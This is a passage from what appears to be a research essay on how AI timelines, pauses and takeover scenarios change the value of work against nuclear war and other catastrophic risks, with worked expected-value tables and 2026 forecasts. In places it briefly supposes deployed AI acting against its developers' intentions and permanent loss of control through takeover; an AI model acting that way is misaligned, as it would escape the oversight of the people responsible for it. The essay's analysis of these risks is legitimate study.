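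Political delay matters most for interventions with a medium lifetime. In the formula, T is the date when the hazard falls, which may be well after the AI arrives. If powerful AI arrives in 5 years but needs another 15 to bring nuclear risk down, a 20-year arsenal reduction keeps all of its benefit instead of 25%. The stockpile keeps all of its benefit with or without the delay, and the asteroid defence still loses 98%.

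### Does the same discount apply to AI safety work?

Aligned AI could also do AI safety research. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* makes this point in reply to people who dismiss research on preventing astronomical-scale suffering because aligned AI could do it if alignment goes well. When the paper was written, OpenAI's alignment team mainly planned to hand alignment work over to AI, and Anthropic planned to do so in part. The paper argues that anyone who discounts other research because AI could do it should discount alignment research too. One reader replied that they already discounted alignment research.

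The discount need not be equally large, and according to the post, alignment research may still make more difference to its own problem than work on the other risks makes to theirs. People have to make AI trustworthy before it can safely take over the rest of the research. That early research is as safe from displacement as the prevention of a war in 2029. But if a funder rejects a 20-year arsenal reduction because AI will make its last 15 years redundant, the same reasoning counts against alignment research whose results nobody will need until AI can safely produce them.

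## Worlds where the transition is delayed or incomplete

Aligned AI makes earlier work redundant only if it arrives and then removes the hazard. In the delay branch, one of these doesn't happen, or not for decades, so nuclear war stays possible and a long-lasting programme keeps much more of its benefit. The running example gives this branch a weight of 0.3, 50 years of exposure and a future worth 0.3, though the last two figures are averages over quite different worlds.

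### Late, incomplete or paused

Powerful AI may arrive late because it is harder to build than people expect. The exposure then lasts until it arrives. If the AI is aligned, the hazard falls afterwards as it would have after an early transition, and the future may be nearly as good. The hazard during the wait is harder to predict. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe the common claim that technological progress has raised existential risk, especially through nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and AI. But progress can also lower risk, for example through better vaccines. Over fifty years it could do a lot of both, so assuming a constant hazard of 0.02% a year is cruder than it is over five years.

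AI could also arrive on schedule and leave the other hazards in place. It might transform medicine and most office work while nuclear powers keep threatening each other much as they do now. Exposure would then last until something else reduced the hazard, perhaps forever, so AI's arrival date would be a poor guide to how long it lasts. The hazard rate after the transition would be close to what it was before, or higher if AI helps attackers. The future would probably be worth much less than if AI had reduced these hazards, because every later generation would have to survive them.

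Finally, governments or companies could deliberately hold AI back. The exposure is then the time until AI would have arrived plus the length of the pause. If the pause ends in a successful launch, the hazard falls as in the aligned branch, and success may be more likely because researchers have had longer to work on alignment. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. A year's delay adds only about 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk. Nuclear risk is larger, but at the hazard rate in the running example, a 15-year pause would add 0.3 percentage points of extinction risk and remove 15 points of AI risk. On these figures the pause is clearly worthwhile. It also quadruples the value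 of a nuclear programme by raising the exposure from 5 years to 20, and better odds at launch would increase that value further. People who campaign for a long pause therefore have more reason than most to support nuclear work.

The steady rate of one point a year is a guess, though, and Bostrom expects progress to be much less even. He thinks safety research would advance very fast for a few weeks or months once researchers had the actual system to study, fairly fast for about another year, and eventually very slowly. So in his model, which counts only the interests of people alive today, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. A two-year pause would raise the exposure in the example from 5 years to 7.

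He also warns that a pause could become a permanent ban, or that enforcing it could require a system of control that makes the world more totalitarian. Exposure to the other risks would then have no natural end, and the future might turn out very badly. So a pause could well be either short or endless, and it might be very unlikely to last close to the average of 15 years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have proposed a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure that supports it, under a treaty of unlimited duration. In 2026, Bostrom took such proposals seriously enough to list more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. That is some reason to give a pause more than negligible weight, but a weak one, because many proposals never become policy and several items on his list concern campaigns that fail or pauses that people evade.

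The table divides the delay branch among these cases. The figures are again invented, chosen to keep the average exposure at 50 years and the average value at 0.3.

| Case | Weight | Exposure | Value of the future | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives late | 0.10 | 50 years | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| AI arrives but leaves the hazard | 0.15 | 60 years | 0.1 | 0.000018 |
| Deliberate pause | 0.05 | 20 years | 0.5 | 0.00001 |
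| Whole delay branch | 0.30 | | | 0.000078 |

The branch now contributes 0.000078 instead of 0.00009, because the case with the longest exposure also has the worst future. The programme's total value falls from 0.00014 to 0.00013. Late arrival accounts for almost two-thirds of the branch's value but a third of its weight, so the case for nuclear work in this branch relies mainly on worlds where the transition is slow but still has a fair chance of going well.

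### How much weight the branch needs

In the simpler version with a single delay branch, delay contributes three times as much as aligned superintelligence for the same weight, because its exposure is ten times as long and its future is worth 0.3 times as much.

The next table varies the weight on delay. Takeover stays at 0.2, and all the change comes out of the aligned branch.

| Weight on delay | Weight on aligned superintelligence | Contribution of delay | Contribution of aligned branch | Total | Delay's share |
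|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.000015 | 0.000075 | 0.00009 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.00003 | 0.00007 | 0.0001 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.00006 | 0.00006 | 0.00012 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.00009 | 0.00005 | 0.00014 | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.00012 | 0.00004 | 0.00016 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.00003 | 0.00018 | 83% |

Delay no longer accounts for most of the programme's value once its weight falls below 0.2. But the total value is much less sensitive to this weight than delay's share of it is. Someone who gives delay a weight of 0.5 values the programme only twice as highly as someone who gives it 0.05, even though they disagree almost completely about where the value comes from. They can often agree on whether to fund the programme without settling when AI will arrive.

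The two people may still want different programmes, because the first should care a lot about whether the cut in risk lasts for decades, while the second mostly needs it to work in the next five years.

The result also depends on the programme lasting as long as the exposure. If it lasts only 20 years, as in the earlier variant where aligned AI cuts the nuclear hazard by 90%, delay contributes 0.00012 per unit of weight and the aligned branch contributes 0.00013. The total is then about 0.0001 whatever the weight on delay, and delay accounts for most of it only if its weight is above about 0.42.

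### Does earlier work survive the transition?

The researcher Michael Aird objects to treating the transition as a cut-off, as Will Aldred does in a short calculation that counts nuclear risk only until the transition. Aird points out that many countries, religions, ideologies and political systems existed before the industrial revolution, the usual yardstick for the AI transition, and lasted for decades or centuries afterwards. People who campaigned for democracy or the abolition of slavery before the industrial revolution also affected the world after it, probably in ways they could have predicted would be good. These effects didn't depend only on how industrialisation went. Similarly, work that improves political institutions now might still make war less likely after an AI transition.

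Aird allows that the transition could change what people should do. For example, a campaigner who had known where the industrial revolution would happen could have concentrated on the countries that were about to become powerful. Aird thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the world after AI will be roughly as different as the cut-off assumes, but he isn't 99% sure that the assumption is almost entirely true.

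In 2021 Aird put the question to Ajeya Cotra, known for her forecasts of when the AI transition will come. Her first intuition was that the best reason to expect an effect to last more than several hundred years is *lock-in*, in which technology preserves values or preferences far more reliably than anything can today. If AI makes such technology possible soon after it arrives, whatever people lock in then could matter more than anything they did earlier. Aird broadly agreed, and would spend more on influencing lock-in around the transition than on other ways of affecting the world after it. But he worried that people were treating "the best reason" as "the only reason", and a substantial chance of early lock-in as a near certainty.

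The contrary view is that AI will change the world so thoroughly that the ordinary ways of influencing it will stop working. A company's promise about how it treats animals may mean nothing if human labour has lost its economic value and the company no longer exists. The same is true of a treaty between two governments if an AI system or a small group takes power from both. On this view, any benefits that present work would have after the transition should count for roughly nothing unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last. The future's great importance doesn't change this, because in a world that nobody can predict, the work could just as easily do harm.

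*Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* describes two camps that both appeal to history. The camp that expects a slower transition argues that new technologies have sustained economic growth without speeding it up, and that people who predict revolutions are usually wrong. The camp that expects a faster one replies that today's growth of about 2% a year is itself historically unusual. Growth was around 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, and the industrial revolution made it about ten times faster. More people produced more ideas, which supported more people, and AI that could build more AI might restart that loop.

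This evidence bears on how fast the economy will change, and only indirectly on whether a treaty or a safety agency would survive. Aird's examples are more direct, but they favor institutions that lasted, because we forget most of those that didn't. The industrial revolution also took generations, so people had time to adapt their laws to it, and it left humans in charge of governments and armies. Institutions would find it much harder to survive a transition that took five years and handed many government and military decisions to machines. It seems reasonable to expect some continuity after a slow or partial transition and much less after a fast and complete one.

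Nuclear work keeps its value after the transition only if both the danger of war and the programme's effect persist. If aligned AI removes the danger, a treaty that is still in force makes no difference. Aird's objection therefore matters mainly for worlds where AI arrives but the hazard remains, and the example already allows for it there by assuming that the programme works for all 60 years. If the transition came after 5 years and ended the programme's effect, those worlds would contribute 0.0000015 instead of 0.000018, and the programme's total value would fall by about 13%. If the programme instead had a 10% chance of becoming irrelevant each year after AI arrived, it would work for about 15 years on average and keep a quarter of its benefit in those worlds.

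The 13% is small because the example values such a world at only 0.1. At 0.5, the same disagreement would account for about two-fifths of the total, so anyone who is optimistic about muddling through needs to decide whether Aird's objection is right.

### What is a muddled future worth?

Published estimates of the future's value suggest that even a good outcome could fall far short of the best one. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) illustrates this with an 80% chance that humanity survives the century and a future that achieves only 10% of the best feasible value. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it might be. The arguments in that essay have since changed his views significantly, so it is hard to state an estimate of this value with confidence.

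However, 0.1 or 0.01 can't go straight into the delay branch, because those numbers compare the future with the best feasible one, while the unit in the running example is the average future under aligned superintelligence. If aligned AI would on average achieve 20% of the best feasible value and a muddled transition 6%, delay is still worth 0.3. General pessimism about the future lowers both percentages, but the split depends on how much better the aligned future is than the muddled one.

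That depends partly on how easily good futures come about. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) explains that if survival very probably leads to a near-best future, there is more to gain from ensuring survival and less from improving the futures in which humanity survives. A muddled world could then be worth nearly as much as an aligned one. If a great future instead requires people to get many difficult things right, they may miss most of the possible value whether the transition is slow or fast.

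If a late transition had the same odds as an early one, with aligned AI 2.5 times as likely as takeover, the future after it would be worth 0.71, compared with 0.5 in the table of cases. If a 15-year pause lowered the chance of takeover by 15 percentage points, the future after it would be worth about 0.86. Using both figures raises the programme's total value from 0.00013 to about 0.00016. The table's lower figures allow for war, tyranny or other setbacks during the delay that leave people less able to manage AI well.

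The probability at which delay starts to contribute more than the aligned branch depends largely on the value of a muddled future. If that value is 1, the threshold is 0.07. If it is 0.1, the threshold is 0.4, and the programme's total value is the same however probable delay is, because a future a tenth as good exactly offsets ten times the exposure. If it is 0.03, the ratio suggested by Bostrom's life expectancies, the threshold is about 0.62, and making delay more probable lowers the programme's value.

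The same dangers can affect both value and exposure, so the two are not separate choices. A world that stays exposed to nuclear war for 50 years is probably exposed to other dangers as well. If those add a 1% risk of extinction each year, humanity has only about a 60% chance of surviving the wait, so the delay branch contributes about 0.000054 instead of 0.00009. The aligned branch hardly changes because its exposure lasts only five years. Delay's share therefore falls from 64% to 53%, assuming the future after the wait is still worth 0.3, which is probably too high for a world that dangerous.

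A future with only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value need not be bleak. A commenter in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warned that a future with a hundred-thousandth of that value can sound barren or neutral, when our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible even with all its harm and pain removed. For someone who cares mainly about people alive now and their children, decades of ordinary life in a muddled world are most of what there is to protect.

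## How the expected arrival date of AI changes the result

The running example gives each scenario one arrival date, 5 years away or 50. Will Aldred's short calculation shows how much depends on that date. He assumed a 0.5% chance of nuclear conflict each year. If the AI transition is 50 years away, the chance that a nuclear conflict comes first is

1 − 0.995^50 = 22%,

and if it is 15 years away, the chance is 7%. Aldred drew a general conclusion. Shorter *timelines*, meaning earlier expected dates for powerful AI, make AI risk more important and make nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics less important, because each has less time to strike.

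The calculation assumes that the chance of nuclear conflict is the same every year, regardless of whether earlier years were quiet, though it may well change as AI advances. It uses the date when AI would arrive if no nuclear conflict happened, since a war that destroyed chip factories would itself delay AI. It also assumes that present work on nuclear risk stops mattering once the transition comes, which Aird disputes. The 0.5% is an illustrative figure for nuclear conflict of any size. It is nearly ten times the yearly rate implied by the superforecasters' estimate for a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so the chance of extinction would be far below 22%.

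A programme that cuts the hazard by a tenth lowers the chance of a conflict by 2 percentage points over 50 years and by 0.7 points over 15. The programme is therefore worth almost two-thirds less if the transition is 15 years away instead of 50, but it still has substantial value.

### Why the mean matters more than the median

This calculation needs the mean wait for AI, but people usually state their timelines as a median, the date by which they think AI is as likely as not to have arrived. When the hazard is small, a programme's benefit is about f × h × T, where T is the wait. Because this is proportional to T, averaging it over all the possible waits gives f × h × (the mean of T).

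Suppose someone gives a 55% chance to a transition in 5 years, 25% to one in 15 years and 20% to one in 60. The median is 5 years, but the mean is

0.55 × 5 + 0.25 × 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 18.5 years.

Using the median of 5 years instead of the mean of 18.5 would understate the programme's benefit by a factor of almost four. The 60-year case accounts for 12 of the 18.5 years, or 65% of the exposure, although this person thinks it unlikely. If the last date were 120 years away instead of 60, the mean would rise to 30.5 years, but the median would still be 5.

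(The running example has the same median and the same mean, since it gives 0.7 to a wait of 5 years and 0.3 to a wait of 50.)

Using the mean time to the transition overstates the risk of conflict when the annual hazard is large, because if the transition is 60 years away, a conflict may happen early on, and the remaining years then add nothing to the risk. At Aldred's 0.5% a year, the chance of a conflict before the transition is 8.4%, and putting the mean of 18.5 years into his formula gives 8.9%. At 2% a year, the chance is 26%, and using the mean gives 31%.

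The late case's share of the value can also be smaller than its share of the exposure. If the future after a 60-year wait is worth 0.3 times as much as the future after a short wait, the late case accounts for 36% of the programme's value instead of 65%.

A programme that lasts only a few years needs a slightly different sum. Each year of its life counts in proportion to the chance that the transition has not yet come:

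expected useful years = the sum, over the years the programme works, of P(no transition yet).

With the dates above, each of the first 5 years counts in full, each of the next 10 counts 45%, and each of the 45 after that counts 20%. A programme that works for 20 years therefore has 5 + 4.5 + 1 = 10.5 useful years on average. A programme that works for 5 years has 5 useful years, whether the late case is 60 or 600 years away.

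This version also works if the transition might never come. Any chance of that makes the mean wait infinite, but a 20-year programme can never have more than 20 useful years.

### Work that takes years to have an effect

If a permanent programme takes 5 years to start working, the useful years fall from 18.5 to 13.5. The 60-year case accounts for 11 of these, or 81%. Someone who relied on the median arrival date would think the programme worthless, because it would start working on the day the transition came.

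In the running example, the same lag means that both fast branches contribute nothing. The delay branch, where AI arrives late, still has 45 years of protection and contributes 0.000081. That is now the programme's total value, a fall of about 42%.

Many real interventions, including new vaccines, have lags like this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an example from outside existential risk, a recent philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. According to an AI forecasting system's assessment, the project's own roadmap put commercial products at least 5 to 7 years away. The system estimated only a 7% chance that such infections in the United States would halve by 2040, partly because large trials, regulatory approval and public adoption all take time. The forecast also assumed that AI would not greatly speed up progress. Fitting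 buildings with better air filters or germicidal ultraviolet lamps, which could also help against a pandemic, means adapting a very large number of rooms.

Arsenal reductions can start at once if a government retires weapons on its own, but a treaty may take years to negotiate and ratify, and dismantling the warheads under inspection takes more years. With the dates above, a 20-year reduction has 10.5 useful years if it starts immediately and 5.25 if it starts after 10 years. Training a new generation of researchers is also slow, as is Forethought's example of helping a candidate into a junior political office in the hope that they later reach a more senior one.

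Other work against the same hazards can have an effect within a year or two. Governments can agree to keep AI out of decisions about launching nuclear weapons, laboratories can start testing wastewater for new pathogens, and aid agencies can plan how to feed people after a war. Adapting to extreme weather reduces harm from climate change sooner than cutting emissions does. So a shorter timeline affects which projects are best within each field much more than it affects the ranking of the fields, at least while the hazards stay the same.

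### Forecasts in late 2026

The earliest of the prominent forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028.

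Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, so much of the argument depends on one uncertain number. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

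Forecasters on the site Metaculus give a later date. As of February 2026, they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Their definition is strict in requiring general robotic abilities, but lax in not requiring long independent projects or new scientific insights.

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) expect AGI even later. AGI there means a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.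 Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

Sentinel, a team of forecasters who monitor global risks, estimated when AI will be much better than the best human at every cognitive task, giving a range of 2028 to 2050 and a median of 2039. The forecast assumed no slowdown and no earlier catastrophe. Weighting the scenarios requires a forecast that assumes no earlier catastrophe.

The table converts these medians into exposure, counted from the end of 2026, and applies Aldred's 0.5% a year.

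| Forecast | What counts as arrival | Median | Exposure | Chance of nuclear conflict first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | better than top experts at virtually all tasks | about the end of 2027 | 1 year | 0.5% |
| Metaculus | four tests, including robotics | 2033 | 7 years | 3.4% |
| Sentinel | much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2039 | 13 years | 6.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | better than most professionals in all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 years | 11% |

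The longest exposure in the table is 24 times the shortest, so a funder who believes the earliest forecast would value the same nuclear programme very differently from one who believes the latest. But these forecasts are medians, so they leave out the late arrivals that matter most.

The institute's expert forecast is the easiest to correct, because the experts gave several dates. Their median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the median to the late 2050s. If we spread the probability evenly between the published dates, the average exposure up to 2100 is about 37 years instead of 24. Around two-fifths of that exposure comes from the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

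Metaculus's two published figures, the chances of AI arriving by 2029 and by 2033, are consistent with very different mean exposures. The mean is about 12 years if the later half of the forecast lies 20 years away on average, and about 24 years if it lies 45 years away.

Even the most aggressive forecast implies more exposure to these risks than it seems to. Someone who gives a 65% chance to a transition within a year, and otherwise expects to wait 20 years on average, has a mean exposure of over 7 years, almost all of it from the 35% chance of a longer wait.

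None of the definitions mentions nuclear weapons or pathogens, and exposure ends only when the hazard falls. If the hazard falls 5 years after the capability arrives, exposure rises by about a fifth on the experts' median forecast, from 24 years to 29, but from 1 year to 6 on the earliest forecast. This delay therefore matters most to people who expect AI soonest.

Lifland and his co-authors also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI development, though they argued in the same post that the companies urgently should. If the companies do slow down, AI will arrive later than forecast, and the world will be exposed to the risk of nuclear war for longer beforehand.

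All of these forecasts change. The Metaculus median was 50 years away in 2020, and it went back up by two years over the year to February 2026. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026*, forecasters generally moved towards later dates in 2025 and earlier ones in 2026. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is a lower bar, reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo then gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and less than three months later he and his colleagues all thought 2027 likely. A funder choosing a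 ten-year programme should expect the forecasts to change several times before it ends.

### When waiting does not add to the risk

The assumption so far has been that more years mean more risk. This is true of what Bostrom calls state risks, such as nuclear war, but not of what he calls step risks, because waiting longer for a dangerous event doesn't in itself make the event more dangerous.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds both state risk and step risk in AI development. A model in use creates state risk because it can act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so each month. Training a stronger model creates step risk because its effects aren't known in advance, and this risk depends on how far the frontier of AI moves, not how fast. Slowing development spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step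 risk unchanged, unless researchers use the extra time to make the steps safer.

The value of a programme against a step risk depends on the chance that aligned AI arrives after the risk does, not on the mean or median wait for AI. Suppose a new biological technique will one day let small groups build a pathogen that could end humanity, and that its arrival carries a 3% chance of extinction. If the technique comes before aligned AI, a programme that removes a tenth of this danger lowers the chance of extinction by 0.3 percentage points. If aligned AI comes first and deals with the danger, the programme achieves nothing. With the dates used earlier (55% at 5 years, 25% at 15 and 20% at 60), the chance that AI comes after the technique is 45% if the technique is 10 years away and 20% if it is 30 years away. Moving the last AI date from 60 years to 120 would raise the mean wait but change neither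 figure.

If nobody knows when the technique will come, the danger looks much more like a state risk, because each year there is some chance that the technique arrives.

### Would a later arrival be safer?

The arrival date is partly a matter of choice, so some researchers have asked which date would be best. In the 2022 paper *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese put the risk from superintelligence at 50%, falling by one percentage point a year through alignment research. Using Ord's figures, he then added up the state risks, which build up during the wait, from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural hazards. The total was about 0.003% a year, some 300 times less than the yearly fall in risk from superintelligence. He thought that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence by a thousand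 years without accumulating much risk.

The other step risks are larger. Ord gave 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics this century, 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity and 1 in 50 for other such risks, which together make about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. These risks are the best argument for hurrying, because if superintelligence comes first and is aligned, it can protect humanity from the other dangerous technologies. If it comes last, people have to survive all of them and then face AI as well. McAleese replied that hurrying also leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit.

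His figures allow a rough comparison of dates if we spread the other step risks evenly over the century. Total risk is 50% if superintelligence arrives immediately, about 27% if it arrives after 25 years, and about 4% if it arrives after 50 years, when alignment is solved. Total risk then rises to around 9% if it arrives after a century. The other dangers add less than 0.1 percentage points a year, so on these numbers waiting is worthwhile as long as alignment research reduces AI risk by more than that each year. However, the assumed steady reduction of one point a year is only a guess.

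Gan calculates how productive safety research would have to be, rather than assuming a rate of progress. His scenario uses inputs based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of control. Doing safety research first, while delaying every milestone by at most a year, reduces that risk to 8% if the research reaches a minimum productivity. Nobody has measured whether it does. But a year of nuclear risk in the running example is only 0.02 percentage points, so the delay would still be worthwhile even if the research fell far short of that minimum.

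Trammell and Aschenbrenner reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In the simplest version of their model, the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Cumulative risk is then the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all the levels:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA,

where A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the hazard at that level and Ȧ is the speed of progress. The chance that humanity survives is e^(−X). Faster progress means less time at every level. If technology eventually makes the world safe, acceleration therefore lowers the total risk, even if it brings some dangerous years closer. If technology never makes the world safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping is the worst choice, because a constant hazard, however small, eventually destroys everyone.

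They illustrate this with a hazard of 0.1% a year that would otherwise keep rising for a time. Jumping ten years ahead in all technology would raise the chance of long-term survival by 0.7 percentage points, from a baseline of about 65%. A programme that removed a tenth of the hazard for those ten years would raise that chance by about 0.07 points, roughly as much as a one-year jump.

The effect of speed is less clear when introducing new technology is dangerous, and not just possessing it. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Crossing a given range of technology then carries a risk proportional to the speed raised to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. If ζ is 2, going twice as fast doubles the risk, and if ζ is a half, it lowers the risk by about 30%. The December 2025 version of the paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026),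 adds that these transition risks can limit the safest speed of progress, but that the safest speed is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

If richer societies also spend more on safety, acceleration becomes even more attractive. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft of this argument, and the authors think their current model withstands his criticism. But they acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result.

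Trammell and Aschenbrenner disagree with McAleese less than it seems. They consider speeding up all technologies together, vaccines as well as pathogens, and say explicitly that holding back particular ones may lower risk more than changing the overall pace. McAleese considers delaying only AI while research on making it safe continues. The two arguments can both be right if AI is unusually dangerous to introduce and the time gained goes into safety research.

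Both also imply that a longer wait is more dangerous when the yearly hazard is high. Work on nuclear and biological risk therefore has the further benefit of making it less dangerous to delay AI, if people turn out to need the time. McAleese mentions this benefit, but the running example leaves it out.

### Where work achieves most

Some people accept that AI may come late but think they should plan as if it will come soon, because their efforts would matter most in that case. Takeover is more likely on a short timeline, and fewer people are prepared for it. Forethought examined this idea for AI work by comparing worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defined *leverage* as the impact that work would have in a given world, leaving aside how likely that world is.

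The leverage of work against takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover. Two Forethought researchers each estimated that value as a fraction of a near-best future, and both found it highest for a 2035 transition. An early transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power, while a late one makes it more likely that China leads, and they thought extreme concentration of power was more likely there. By their estimates, work on takeover risk would need to achieve a 30–50% larger reduction in the 2027 world than in the 2035 world to do as much good.

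They thought that experienced researchers who can start now may well manage this. Funders probably can't, because there is too little time to spend large sums well before 2027. Later there will be more organisations to fund and perhaps AI researchers to hire. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively preferred the longest timelines. Forethought called the study rough, and the two researchers said that if they had made their estimates on another day, the numbers might have favoured 2027.

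The same estimates give a clearer answer for nuclear work. If a programme starts immediately and lasts until the transition, it reduces risk in proportion to the exposure, so its leverage is proportional to the exposure multiplied by the value.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Exposure | Value of the future (two estimates) | Exposure × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 year | 0.21 and 0.044 | 0.21 and 0.044 |
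| 2035 | 9 years | 0.27 and 0.068 | 2.4 and 0.61 |
| 2045 | 19 years | 0.14 and 0.043 | 2.7 and 0.82 |

The programme does at least ten times as much good in the 2035 and 2045 worlds as in the 2027 world. The difference would be larger if the table included takeover, which Forethought thinks is less likely on longer timelines. A one-year programme would have no such advantage, and would do the most good in the 2035 world, where the future is worth most. So the advice to plan for an early transition may suit an AI safety researcher, but it would lead someone who works on long-lasting nuclear agreements to focus on the worlds where those agreements do the least good.

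The two researchers also estimated the chance that war, engineered pandemics or similar disasters would ruin the future within about a century, assuming no takeover and no extreme concentration of power. One gave 3%, 4% and 5% for the three dates, and the other gave 1.5%, 3% and 4.5%. If this risk grew in proportion to the wait, it would be 19 times as high in the 2045 world as in the 2027 world, but it is less than twice as high in the first researcher's estimates and three times as high in the second's. Much of the danger must therefore come during or after the transition. One of them suggests, for example, that a very sudden transition might be over before a rival saw a reason to go to war, while a very slow one would leave time for treaties.

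The extra 18 years add only 2 or 3 percentage points, or 0.11 to 0.17 points a year. This rate is still five to eight times the hazard in the running example, though it includes disasters that people would survive but with worse prospects. The researchers describe these numbers as guesses, but if they are about right, a programme that still worked during the transition could be worth far more than one would estimate from the years of exposure before it.

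## When AI changes the other risks: hazard rates and the independence assumption

The running example uses the same hazard rate, 0.02% a year, in all three AI scenarios, though they differ in how long the hazard lasts and what the future is worth. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but the rate probably differs between scenarios, because AI will affect wars and pandemics before it transforms the world. It might teach more people to make a pathogen, or help doctors notice an outbreak sooner.

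If the hazard depends on the scenario, a programme's long-term value depends on which scenarios are more dangerous. Extra danger raises that value in scenarios that lead to a good future, but adds nothing to it in scenarios that lead to a takeover if the takeover world is worth nothing.

### The error in multiplying averages

In the running example, multiplying the average cut in risk by the average value of the future gives 0.000218. This is 56% higher than the true value of 0.00014 because it omits the covariance between the two. If the hazard is the same in every branch, the whole error comes from differences in waiting time between branches. If the hazard differs too, the covariance also depends on the annual hazard in each branch.

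Now suppose AI raises the nuclear hazard fivefold in the aligned branch, to 0.1% a year, and the programme still removes a tenth of it. The cut in risk in that branch rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005, and the total rises to 0.00034. Multiplying the averages gives 0.000336, so the error is now very small, because the higher hazard in the best branch happens to offset the longer exposure in the delay branch.

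| Where AI raises the hazard | True value | Product of the averages | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.00014 | 0.000218 | 56% too high |
| Aligned branch, fivefold | 0.00034 | 0.000336 | 1% too low |
| Aligned branch, tenfold | 0.00059 | 0.000484 | 18% too low |
| Takeover branch, fivefold | 0.00014 | 0.000266 | 90% too high |
| Aligned and takeover branches, fivefold | 0.00034 | 0.000384 | 13% too high |
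| All three branches, fivefold | 0.0007 | 0.00109 | 56% too high |

So even the direction of the error depends on which branches have the extra hazard. A higher hazard in every branch makes the programme more valuable but does not change the percentage error.

Keeping the branches separate doesn't help if they all use one average hazard. Forecasters usually give a single figure for a given year, which averages over all the AI futures they think possible. If the hazard is 0.1% in the aligned branch and 0.02% in the other two, the average is 0.06%. Using 0.06% in every branch gives 0.00042 instead of 0.00034, because the 50 years of the delay branch are then assigned a rate that is partly due to fast AI.

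The fivefold case also assumes that the programme removes a tenth of the new danger as well as the old, which may be wrong. A treaty that retires old missiles does little about a crisis that starts with a faulty AI warning system. If all the added danger is of that kind, the programme is still worth only about 0.00014. But work aimed at the added danger could remove much more than a tenth of it. In Clatterbuck's example, AI makes it more useful to control the ingredients of biological weapons.

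### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Most of the numerical evidence that hazard rates change over time concerns biological risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* calculated yearly rates from the 2022 tournament's pandemic forecasts. Both superforecasters and experts expected a higher yearly risk from engineered pandemics in 2030–2050 than in the years to 2030, and a decline after 2050. The experts' figure nearly doubled, while their figure for natural pandemics rose by about half. These forecasts show how risk might change from period to period, but they don't separate the effect of AI from that of everything else that will happen by 2050.

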